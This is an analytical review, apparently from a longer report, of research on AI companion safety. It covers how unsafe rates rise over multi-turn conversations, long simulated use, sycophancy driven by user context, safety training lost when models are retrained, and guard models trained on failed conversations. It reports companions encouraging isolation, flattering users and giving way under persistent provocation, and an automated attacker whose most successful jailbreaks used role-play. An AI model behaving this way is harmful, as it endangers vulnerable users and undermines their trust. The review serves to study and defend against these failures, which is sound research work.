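| Unsafe rate | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 9.80% | 19.71% | 25.08% | 28.14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (safest overall) | 1.24% | 3.50% | 5.09% | 5.39% |
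| Qwen3-32B (least safe overall) | 23.02% | 40.49% | 51.30% | 57.91% |

The choice of model mattered more than the number of turns. At seven turns, Qwen3-32B failed more than ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. But even GPT-5.6 Luna did poorly on infidelity, failing in 27% of those settings, in which a companion might profess love for someone other than the user. A developer who tested it only for hate speech or self-harm would have missed these failures.

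### What the rise from 9.8% to 28.1% shows

If the average model had a 9.8% chance of failing at every turn, it would fail at least once in 1 − 0.902^7, or about 51%, of seven-turn conversations. The reported rate is far lower, at 28%. Nine of the ten models individually also failed less often than expected from their one-turn rates. The exception is MiniMax-M3, which failed in 18.5% of seven-turn conversations, slightly more than the expected 17.0%. So the overall rise reflects more chances to fail and is not evidence that models become less safe with each turn.

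One reason for the shortfall is probably that some settings are much harder than others. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of failing at each turn in three settings out of ten, and never fails in the other seven. Its results would look like this:

| Turns | Reported average | Constant 9.8% chance in every setting | 30% chance in three settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
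| 3 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 51.4% | 27.5% |

The last column matches the reported figures to within a percentage point, even though the imagined model never gets worse. Two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so the match is weak evidence about the real settings. But it shows that the figures can rise steeply without the model getting worse.

The simulated user's pacing may matter too, because its opening message can be milder than what follows. *CompanionSafe* reports that, in the seven-turn conversations that failed, about 16% of first unsafe replies came at the opening turn, 40% at turns two and three, 28% at turns four and five, and 16% at the last two turns. For a conversation that had been safe until then, this works out at a 4.6% chance of failing at the opening turn, about 6.1% per turn at turns two and three, 4.7% per turn at turns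 four and five, and 3.0% per turn at the last two. The risk peaks just after the user has had a chance to push back, and the later fall would be expected if the hardest settings had already produced failures.

The opening reply was unsafe in 9.8% of the one-turn conversations but in only about 4.6% of the seven-turn ones, even though the simulated user's published instructions do not mention the conversation's length. This may be because the researchers timed unsafe replies by the ones that the judge quoted as evidence, and with seven replies to choose from, the judge may have quoted a later, worse one. The risk per turn falls if the 9.8% figure is right, but stays roughly level if the 4.6% figure is right, since a constant 4.6% chance per turn would give a total of 28% over seven turns, almost exactly the reported rate.

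Neither result rules out deterioration. A model could get worse within each hard setting while the average failure rate falls, because the settings most likely to fail drop out of the count early. CompanionEval also stops counting after the first unsafe reply, so its rates do not show whether a companion returns to safe replies. Seven turns is also short compared with the median of 47 turns per user in the histories that Nguyen and colleagues collected.

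### Thirty simulated days

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a month of daily conversations between users and AI companions. In its framework, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), one part invents the day's events, another plays the user and a third scores the companion. The simulated users fall into four age groups between 3 and 29. Each age group has six dimensions of risk, 24 in total, and each dimension is tested with users of low, moderate and high vulnerability. The study ran six general-purpose models in companion roles, for a total of 432 trials of 30 simulated days, with up to seven turns a day.

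This simulated user changes over time, unlike the one in CompanionEval. The software stores traits such as separation anxiety as numbers between 0 and 1. After each day, a model adjusts every number by at most 0.2, depending on the conversation. The software then turns the numbers into an inner monologue, which guides what the user says the next day. It also summarises past conversations and gives the three most relevant summaries to both the user and the companion.

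GPT-4.1 scores each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). To measure whether safety lasts, Shen and colleagues compare each trial's average score so far with its score on the first day. If *s*₁ is the first day's score, the retention on day *t* is:

R_t = percentage of trials in which (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_t) / *t* ≥ *s*₁

They summarise the 30 days as the area under the retention curve, which they call AULC. It is the average height of the curve, found by averaging each pair of neighbouring days and then averaging the 29 results:

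AULC = (1/29) × [(R₁ + R₂)/2 + (R₂ + R₃)/2 + … + (R₂₉ + R₃₀)/2]

By day 30 retention had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety, and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns.

### What the curve would look like if nothing changed

Retention is always 100% on day 1 because the average of a single day's score equals that score. From day 2, a trial counts as retained if the average score of its later days is at least as high as its first day's score.

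If a model never changes and its daily scores only fluctuate around a fixed mean, about half the trials will by chance start on a better day than usual, and the average of their later scores will fall below the first day's score. If scores fall evenly on both sides of the mean and never tie, expected retention drops to 50% on day 2 and stays there, which gives an AULC of about 51.

| Model | Retention on day 30 | AULC |
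|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 51.4% | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.6% | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 54.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 48.0 |
| *No change (even scores, no ties)* | *50%* | *51* |

The reported values lie on both sides of the 50% baseline and average 47%. Each model had 72 trials, so a model with no change would usually land between about 39% and 61% by chance. Only MiniMax-M2.5 falls outside that range, by a small margin, and one such result among six models is not surprising.

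However, the true baseline may be above 50%, because scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4 and ties count as retained. If one trial in five scored 4 every day and the rest fluctuated evenly, the baseline would be 60%, and the reported values would suggest some decline.

Skewed scores can raise or lower the baseline substantially. A model that scores 4 on 70% of days and 2 on the others has a mean of 3.4. Seven trials in ten start at 4 and then fall below it, so retention ends near 30%. A worse model that scores 2 on 70% of days and 4 on the others ends near 70%. A model that is usually safe but has occasional bad days can therefore have lower retention than a less safe one. This might explain why GPT-5 had the highest average safety of the six models but the second-lowest retention, though checking would require the distribution of its daily scores.

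Shen and colleagues also lower some scores retroactively. When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks for earlier replies that led to the low score, and each day it identifies loses a point. Lowering a later day's score pulls a trial below its baseline, while lowering day 1's score makes the baseline easier to meet, so the net effect on the curve is hard to predict.

The levelling-off after about 20 days is weak evidence too. By day 25, a new score counts for only one twenty-fifth of the running average, so the curve would flatten even if the model's behaviour were still changing. Plotting each day's average score, or comparing the first week with the last, would show directly whether models got worse.

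Without the distribution of scores, the retention curves can't establish whether there was a decline. The average scores are more useful because they do not depend on the first day. Models did worst at supporting young adults' autonomy (1.92 out of 4) and at encouraging them to keep up real-life relationships (2.06). All six models handled attempts to test the limits of intimacy less well when the teenager's vulnerability was moderate than when it was high or low. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs do not.

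### Replika and Character.AI with simulated users

The tests above put general-purpose models in companion roles. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested a commercial product by connecting simulated users to Replika accounts. The nine simulated users, or personas, had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an incel identity (a man hostile to women over his lack of relationships). Each persona first exchanged 40 ordinary messages with Replika about family, work and hobbies to give the account some history, then went through a series of risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. A second model checked each persona's messages before they were sent and returned any that were out of character for rewriting.

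GPT-5 classed 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, and its labels matched human ones 87% of the time on a sample. The rate varied greatly by topic:

- 62.5% when a persona with an eating disorder talked about compensating for having eaten
- 56.2% when a persona with post-traumatic stress talked about drinking or drugs
- 46.9% when a persona with depression was withdrawing from other people
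- 0% when a persona with depression expressed active suicidal thoughts, and 0% in all four anxiety scenarios

Each of these rates comes from only about 30 replies in two conversations, so one bad conversation could account for much of a high rate. The range still supports the idea that a minority of settings produce most failures.

Replika was rarely hostile. About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored what the persona had said. This is harmless when someone describes a hobby, but when a persona stated an intention to do something risky, 72% of these replies were harmful. Replika told one persona who was withdrawing from others, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Dana's companion, in the invented example earlier, made much the same mistake.

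When Juneja and Lomidze ran the same personas on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. Neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, because the researchers chose high-risk personas and topics. They also pooled replies from all points in the conversations, so the percentages do not show whether the companions got worse as the conversations went on.

### Is it the length or the content?

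People who study chatbots often say safeguards weaken in long conversations. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US think tank, made this point in Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* (2026). But long conversations also tend to be more personal and contain more of the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these possible causes, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed.

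In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 general-purpose models for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing when the user needs correction or resistance. They gave the models the same test messages after different kinds of context. The long conversations ran to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

| What the model read before the test message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
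|---|---|
| Long conversation about unrelated maths and science | −1.45 |
| Long conversation that included personal material | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then the long science conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

Longer conversations alone slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, but personal content increased it, even when that content came from a different user's conversation. A single paragraph about the user had the largest effect, raising the rate in all 14 models by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini).

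Those users and profiles were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with two weeks of real context from 38 people. The largest increases in agreement occurred with memory profiles, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more sycophantic after synthetic context unrelated to the user, so context length may still matter for those models.

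Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no factual questions, either at the start of a conversation or after up to 20 turns. When those turns were procedural chatter, accuracy rose with the number of turns. When they hinted at the wrong answer, one model, Qwen2.5, became less accurate as the conversation lengthened and less likely to answer that it did not know. The study did not test companion conversations, but its results again suggest that the effect of length depends on what the conversation contains.

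Tests on riskier conversations give more reason for concern. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 18 people who experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. A model reads a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply, discard it and continue from the original log, so every model faces the same history. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

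A long log may contain many bad replies from the original chatbot, which a new model could imitate. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour in question. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points and that of relationship-building replies, such as expressions of romantic affection, by about 6. The extra messages also lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The adjustment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of what the user had said in those messages. To separate them, the researchers would need to add 350 unrelated messages and compare the results.

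In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models with a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. They scored every reply, so their results show what happens after a first failure, which CompanionEval cannot show. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but this fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st.

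The safety of individual replies did decline, and it kept declining even as the user's messages became milder. But the length of the conversation may not be the cause. A model's earlier unsafe replies stay in the text it reads, so a model that gives in once and then carries on in the same way would produce a similar curve. Salmani and Lewis say their design cannot separate this from the effects of repetition or length. They also tested only two requests, neither of which was about companionship.

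Developers could run all of these tests before release, so the results support longer and more personal pre-release testing at least as much as they support frequent updates. A developer who tests a companion with an empty memory will miss the effect of the user profile. Static alignment faces a harder problem after release, because real memories keep growing in ways that no fixed set of test profiles can fully cover.

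### What simulated users leave out

The choice of model to play the user can change the results more than the length of the conversation does. *CompanionSafe* ran the same 130 settings with four different simulated users and three companion models. The overall unsafe rate was 5.13% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Its main tests used Gemini 3.8 Flash because that model provoked the most failures. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it means the 28% rate describes persistent and skilful provocation.

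The same problem affects TSJ's comparison of age groups. Companions scored lowest with the oldest group (2.64 out of 4) and with children aged 3 to 6 (2.91), while both middle groups averaged about 3.17. GPT-4o played the oldest and youngest users, Qwen-Max played those aged 7 to 13, and Llama 4 Maverick played the teenagers. Shen and colleagues chose each model for how convincingly it played its age group, but the differences in safety could come from the models playing the users as well as from the users' ages. Having every model play every age group would help separate the two effects.

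Simulations also depend on assumptions about how a companion affects its user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real chat logs and found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other's delusional statements fits much better than one in which the chatbot does not influence the user. In CompanionEval, the simulated user keeps pursuing the same goal whatever the companion says. In TSJ, the companion can change the simulated user, but another language model determines by how much, within limits the researchers set. If a simulated teenager becomes more dependent over 30 days, that reflects those choices, and nobody has checked them against how real teenagers change over a month of use.

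Finally, a test may not reproduce the product that people use. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the histories from their logs, 50% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86% of the original replies. Most of the original replies had come from a version of the same model. Some of this gap arises because the researchers had picked conversations in which the original chatbot behaved badly. But the original product may also have used a different system prompt, a different version of the model or memories from other conversations. Moore and colleagues warn that their test may therefore underestimate how often some deployed chatbots behave this way.

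## Can a model be retrained without losing its earlier safety training?

Retraining a model can undo much of its earlier safety training, even when the new training data is harmless. Developers can prevent most of this loss with precautions that take fairly little effort, at least in small general-purpose models, but small losses still add up over successive updates. Most of the research measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while much of what makes a companion safe has little to do with refusing. None of the six studies discussed here tested companions.

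### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Suppose a developer trains a companion on a few thousand maths problems to make it better at helping with homework. The training makes correct solutions more likely, but it doesn't check how the model would now respond to a request for help with a crime. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so changing them to improve maths can also change which requests the model refuses. Researchers use the term *catastrophic forgetting* for when a network loses an earlier skill because training on a new task changes the weights that skill relied on.

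Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much less safe a model can become when it is retrained. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained it on a new task. Its unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely, was 66.0% after training on 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after Python coding, and 6.2% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative. All three datasets were harmless, so a developer can't predict the damage just by checking new data for harmful content.

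Refusals may be especially easy to lose. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. If retraining changes the opening, little else stops the model from answering.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, draw on two other ideas. One is that a model's original training text vastly outweighs its safety data, so further training tends to pull it back towards its original behaviour. The other is that safe models sit in a "safety basin", where small changes to the weights make little difference until they cross the basin's edge and refusals collapse abruptly. If the second idea is right, a developer who sees almost no loss of safety after one update can't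 assume the next will be equally harmless.

### Mixing old safety examples into new training

The most obvious remedy is *replay*, which means keeping some of the old safety examples and mixing them into the new training. Alssum and colleagues had the best overall results with a version called dark experience replay, or DER. Before retraining, the developer stores a few hundred harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next word. Training then minimises

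loss = (error on the new task) + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

where the second term is a sum over all the stored scores. The number λ sets how heavily a departure from the old behaviour counts against the model. Plain replay teaches the model to repeat a particular refusal, whereas DER also preserves how likely the other wordings were.

| New training data | Unsafe rate, plain training | Unsafe rate, DER | Score on the new task, plain → DER |
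|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% → 22.0% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4% → 94.4% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7% → 18.9% |
| Maths, with 10% harmful examples | 76.7% | 2.3% | 22.4% → 20.8% |

The last row matters to anyone who trains on real conversations, because some of those conversations will contain harmful replies. (A later section covers the further problems with training on users' ratings.) DER also needs few old examples. The maths runs used 250, equal to 5% of the new data, and cutting this to 50 raised the unsafe rate in the last row only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

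The main drawback was unnecessary refusals. In the run with harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain training. This comparison makes plain training look better than it is, because a model that answers nearly everything will refuse almost nothing. But 14.4% would still be a serious problem in a companion, whose users may bring up self-harm or abuse because they want to talk about it.

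Another method, learning without forgetting, refused only 3.0% of those prompts and had a similar unsafe rate of 2.7%. It keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to what it was before retraining, without storing old examples. But when Alssum and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples to 20%, the method's unsafe rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's rose to 3.5%. A developer who is unsure how clean the data is would probably do better to use DER and accept some unnecessary refusals.

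### Leaving out the examples that do the most damage

Replay is harder for a company that builds its companion on someone else's model, because the company may not have the original safety data. Bach and colleagues do without that data by choosing which new examples to train on.

The method uses the *gradient* of each example, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that example would change if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. An example with a long gradient changes the weights more, usually because the desired answer is far from what the model would have written. The method discards examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on those whose gradients are closest to the median length. By default, it keeps a fifth of each batch.

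Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in turn (general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension) and averaged the unsafe rate over the four stages:

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, accounting for nearly half of the improvement for LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3, so some of the benefit seems to come from training on less data. Results also vary widely around the averages from stage to stage, with a standard deviation of 17 points for LLaMA-3.1 even under gradient selection. The method requires about 51% more computation.

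The examples that pulled the model hardest away from its earlier safety training tended to require a very short answer where the safe model would have written at length. Much of the damage may therefore come from the format of the new data rather than its subject. This could help explain why harmless data can do so much harm. However, the film reviews also call for one-word answers, and they did the least damage in the tests by Alssum and colleagues.

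Selecting training examples with small gradients could backfire when an update is meant to correct the model. Suppose staff want to retrain the companion used by Dana, the invented user from the first section, so that it stops making it easier for her to avoid her friend Priya. The most useful examples would be those where the desired reply differs most from what the companion currently writes. These will often have large gradients, so the method might discard the examples the staff need.

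### Removing the part of an update that would disturb old behaviour

Instead of dropping a whole example, a developer can keep it and remove only the part of its gradient that would affect the behaviour they want to protect. This is *orthogonal gradient projection*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the formula

g′ = g − U Uᵀ g

Here g is the gradient from the new training, and the columns of U are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Uᵀg measures how much of g lies along each protected direction. Multiplying by U turns those amounts back into a vector, and subtracting that vector from g leaves an update that doesn't move the model along any protected direction.

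Take a model with only two weights and a gradient of g = (3, 4), and suppose that the first axis is protected:

- U is the column (1, 0), so Uᵀg = 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3
- U Uᵀ g = 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0)
- g′ = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4)

With a step size of 0.1, plain training would change the weights by (−0.3, −0.4), while projected training changes them by (0, −0.4), leaving the first weight unchanged. Projected training also learns the new task more slowly. For a small step, the error on the new task falls in proportion to 4² = 16 instead of 3² + 4² = 25, so each step reduces the error only 64% as much. If the gradient had been (3, 0), projection would have removed all of it, and the model could not have learned from that example.

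The protected behaviour stays unchanged only to a first approximation, and only for a small step from the current weights. The directions that matter shift over many steps, so Sun and colleagues recompute them regularly. In one set of runs, the original model scored 3.33% on a test of factual recall. After training, it scored 3.35% when they recomputed the directions every five steps. When they computed the directions only once, it scored 1.50%, slightly worse than the 1.57% with no projection.

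These experiments protected general abilities during safety training, which is the reverse of protecting safety during later training. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%, whereas projected training lowered it only to 63.0%. But projected training improved the model slightly less on a test of refusing harmful requests, where it reached 87.4 instead of 90.5. Protecting safety uses the same formula, with U computed from a different behaviour.

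### Protecting safety over a sequence of updates

A companion that stays in service for years will have many updates, so a method that works once may not be enough. SafeAnchor uses projection to protect safety while a model learns one specialist field after another. Guo and colleagues repeat four steps for each field:

1. They use 500 safety examples to find the directions in which a change to the weights would most affect safe replies. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the measured sensitivity.
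2. They train on the new field while projecting out those directions, less strictly in layers that matter less for safety. An additional penalty discourages changes in how the model responds to the safety examples.
3. They test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, they retrain it briefly with safety examples mixed in.
4. They recompute the protected directions and merge them with the old ones.

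The safety score in their tests averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias, and higher is better. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it changed as follows:

| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
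| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The starting score of 91.4 is surprisingly high. It implies a truthfulness score of at least 74%, even if the model was perfect on the other two measures. The newer models that Bach and colleagues retrained scored between about 38% and 50% on the same truthfulness test. A difference in scoring may explain the gap, but the comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute values.

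Mixing in safety examples worked much less well for Guo and colleagues than for Alssum and colleagues, who found that even plain replay kept the unsafe rate at 5.8% in the maths run with harmful examples. But Alssum and colleagues tested a single update, measured only refusals and replayed examples from the same dataset that had made the model safe. Guo and colleagues took their examples from another dataset and used a learning rate four times as high, which makes each training step larger. Developers should therefore not assume that any set of safety examples will work.

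SafeAnchor greatly slows the decline, but the score still falls by about two points per update. This is an example of *update creep*, a loss of safety that adds up over many updates even though each one passes its own check. If the score kept falling at that rate through two years of monthly updates, it would end at about 44, roughly where plain training ended after three updates. Guo and colleagues tested only five updates, so this figure is an extrapolation.

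Their monitoring step guards against one common cause of creep by comparing each new version with the original model. Comparing it with the previous version would allow a small loss at every update. The score still fell by 6.2 points over the first three updates. Refusals count for a third of the score, so if the monitor kept them within 5% of their starting level, they can explain at most about 1.7 of those points. The rest would have to come from truthfulness and bias, which the monitor did not test. A companion could lose good habits in the same way while its refusals stayed intact and it passed every check.

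### Certifying an update in advance

All of these methods require the developer to retrain the model and then test whether it is still safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes working out beforehand which changes to the weights are acceptable.

A toy filter with one weight, *w*, flags a threatening message whenever 2*w* is greater than 1, so any *w* above 0.5 works. A developer could certify the range from 0.6 to 1.4, then retrain the filter on any data by any method. If training pushes *w* down to 0.3, the software moves it back to 0.6, and the filter still flags the message.

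For a larger network, the method finds a range for every weight and calculates the worst result any combination of weights within those ranges could produce. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this on image classifiers and on a hate-speech classifier. They certified the hate-speech classifier's accuracy on one dataset and retrained it on five others. It kept a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first dataset but sometimes learned the new ones slightly less well.

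The guarantee applies exactly only to the examples used to calculate it. With 1,000 examples, a standard bound extends it to new messages of the same kind at 95% confidence, but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The guarantee no longer applies if the kind of message changes, as it does in a companion's conversations over the months.

The certified ranges also have to let the weights change enough to learn later tasks. In a digit-recognition test, the network scored 20% on the next task when the ranges were calculated without any knowledge of it. The score rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of that task to decide which weights could still change.

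The bigger obstacle is model size, because the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic with every layer, until the early layers of a deep network can hardly change. The hate-speech test avoided this by retraining only a single layer on top of a frozen language model. This approach would suit the final layer of a guard model, but it falls far short of certifying what a companion will write.

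### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Preserving old safety training does not help with dangers the original developers never thought of. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training loop in which one model keeps looking for ways to get harmful answers out of another.

The attacker starts with strategies taken from ten research papers. It tries them on the defender, analyses the attempts that failed and tries again. The researchers train the attacker on the attempts that worked, then freeze it and train the defender to refuse those attacks, adding 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep the defender helpful. To limit forgetting, they train each new defender from the original model rather than the previous defender, so damage from one round does not carry over to the next.

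They tested each pair of models on 100 harmful goals not used in training. An attack counted as successful if at least one of eight attempts got a harmful answer.

| Attack success | Start of round | After the attacker trained | After the defender trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 55% | 73% | 4% |
| Round 2 | 4% | 9% | 7% |

The first round made a large difference. In the second, the defender's training lowered attack success by only two goals out of 100, which could easily be chance, but it also lowered the success rate of a separate attack from outside the loop from 96% to 38%. Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to tell whether the attacker would eventually run out of new attacks or pull ahead of the defender.

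The loop could cause particular trouble for companions, because role-play is much of what people use them for. In the first round, fiction and role-play were the most common successful strategies, at about a quarter of the total. In the second round they made up less than 5%. This is clear progress for a general assistant, but a defender trained this way might treat harmless stories as attacks. The standard ability tests didn't involve role-play. The average score on them stayed at about 56%, although the instruction-following score fell from 60% to 54%.

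Later studies by Bach and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues tested longer sequences of four and five updates, but with ordinary training data and no attacker. *CompanionSafe* applies a related idea to companions, using a guard model that also learns from provoked failures.

### Behaviour with no single correct reply

Refusals are convenient to study because they are easy to recognise. It is much harder to say what Dana's companion should have written in week 6, when Priya had invited her out and she didn't feel like going. The companion could have suggested going for an hour, offered to help her pick another day, or agreed that she needed a rest. Any of these might be right, depending on how often she had turned Priya down recently. More encouragement isn't always better, since a companion that urged her to go out every evening would be tiresome and sometimes wrong.

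DER might work better here than its use on refusals suggests. It preserves the old model's scores for many possible words, so it does not need one correct reply. If a developer stored a few hundred long conversations like Dana's, DER could in principle keep the companion about as likely to bring up Priya as it was before. But the old model must already have handled these conversations well, because replay would preserve bad behaviour too. The stored conversations would also need to include the earlier weeks. Alssum and colleagues stored single requests, which would not capture a behaviour that depends on what the user said a month ago.

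Projection also needs example conversations, and it seems to protect only what those examples represent. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness, the score for factual recall fell to 1.94%, compared with 3.17% when they protected truthfulness. Protecting a companion's refusals would therefore probably do little to preserve how it talks about a user's friends. That behaviour may also depend on many more directions than refusals do, so protecting it could leave the model less room to learn anything new.

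Certification and SafeAnchor's monitoring both require a score. A developer could have reviewers, or a language model acting as a judge, estimate how often a companion supports outside friendships when that makes sense. The developer would try to keep that share within a range rather than maximize it. Reviewers would probably disagree about this more than they do about refusals, which would make a loss of two points per update very hard to see.

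A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take a companion that handles such conversations well and retrain it on homework help or a new persona, once with replay of those conversations and once without. They would then count how often each version still mentions the friend the user has stopped seeing.

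## Can the safeguards around a model learn from failures and from a user's history?

A developer can also leave a companion's weights alone and update the safeguards around it. A guard model trained on failed companion conversations catches relational harms that general guards miss, but it still missed most of the harm in one collection of real conversations. Notes from a user's earlier conversations seem to help when the danger is suicide or violence. Safeguards that rewrite themselves have worked on agents that perform tasks, but the two described below were not built for companions. Serious risk is so rare among users that most alarms will be false, which limits how an operator can reasonably respond to them.

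### Turning a failed conversation into training examples

*CompanionSafe*, the source of the unsafe rates discussed earlier for conversations of one to seven turns, also uses the failed conversations to train a guard model called CompanionGuard. When the judge labels a conversation unsafe, it cites the replies that made it so. Each unsafe conversation then provides two training examples. The unsafe example ends with the earliest cited reply, and the safe example ends with the companion's reply before that.

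In an invented case, a user tells a companion playing her boyfriend that she is visiting her sister this weekend. Its first reply asks about the sister, and its second tells the user it will miss her. The third orders her to cancel the trip, and the fourth threatens to leave her. If the judge cites the third and fourth replies as unsafe, the safe example ends after the second reply and the unsafe one after the third. The researchers discard the rest of the conversation. The two examples share a topic and differ by one exchange, so the guard model can't tell them apart just by detecting a jealous boyfriend.

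This produced 17,703 examples, of which the researchers kept 857 for testing. Training started from Llama Guard 3, a small general-purpose guard model, and took about half an hour on eight processors, so an operator could repeat it every week.

CompanionGuard labels each example as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 labels, which gives a rare harm the same weight as a common one. CompanionGuard scored 68.31, while OpenAI's general guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 37.36 when given the same list of harms.

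Much of that lead comes from naming the right kind of harm. An operator deciding whether to block a reply mostly needs to know whether it is safe, and the reported accuracy and F1 scores are enough to work out how each model did on that simpler question:

| Model | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% | 68.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% | 57.21 |
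| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% | 55.87 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 46% | 19% | 37.36 |
| Llama Guard 3, before training | 16% | 3% | 20.20 |

CompanionGuard has the best balance, but no operator could use a guard that interrupted a quarter of safe conversations. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the safe examples are unusually difficult. Each one comes from just before a failure, while a simulated user was pushing for one. CompanionGuard therefore never trained on a conversation that stayed safe to the end, though that gap would be easy to fill.

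Finding the first unsafe reply made little difference. When the researchers trained on whole failed conversations instead, macro-F1 fell by only about one point, to 67.33. Most of the benefit seems to come from simply having examples of companion failures.

### Does it work outside its own benchmark?

The 857 test examples came from the same simulated users, the same list of harms and the same judge as the training examples. A guard model could therefore do well on them partly by learning patterns specific to those simulated users and that judge.

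The labels are also less certain than they look. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was told which behaviour each conversation was meant to provoke. When the same model served as a guard without that hint, its verdicts matched the labels only 72% of the time.

Two collections of real companion conversations better show how well the training works outside the data it was built on. On CompanionHarm, which has 1,391 conversations labelled with the same 13 harms, CompanionGuard's macro-F1 was 19.11, barely above the 17.34 of Llama Guard 3 without this training. CompanionGuard caught about 32% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. The training helped more on AICompanionBench, a set of 2,123 Replika conversations collected from Reddit, where it raised macro-F1 from 23.34 to 41.52.

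The guard learned something that applies to real conversations, but far less than you would expect from its headline score. Some of the drop may be due to differences in how each research group applied the labels.

Learning from provoked failures also requires someone to think of provoking them. None of the 13 harms clearly covers what happened to Dana, whose companion stayed pleasant while she withdrew from her friend Priya. The closest may be "disregard", which includes being inconsiderate of a user's needs. CompanionGuard's F1 for that label was only 24, even on its own benchmark.

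### Updating a guard by rewriting its instructions

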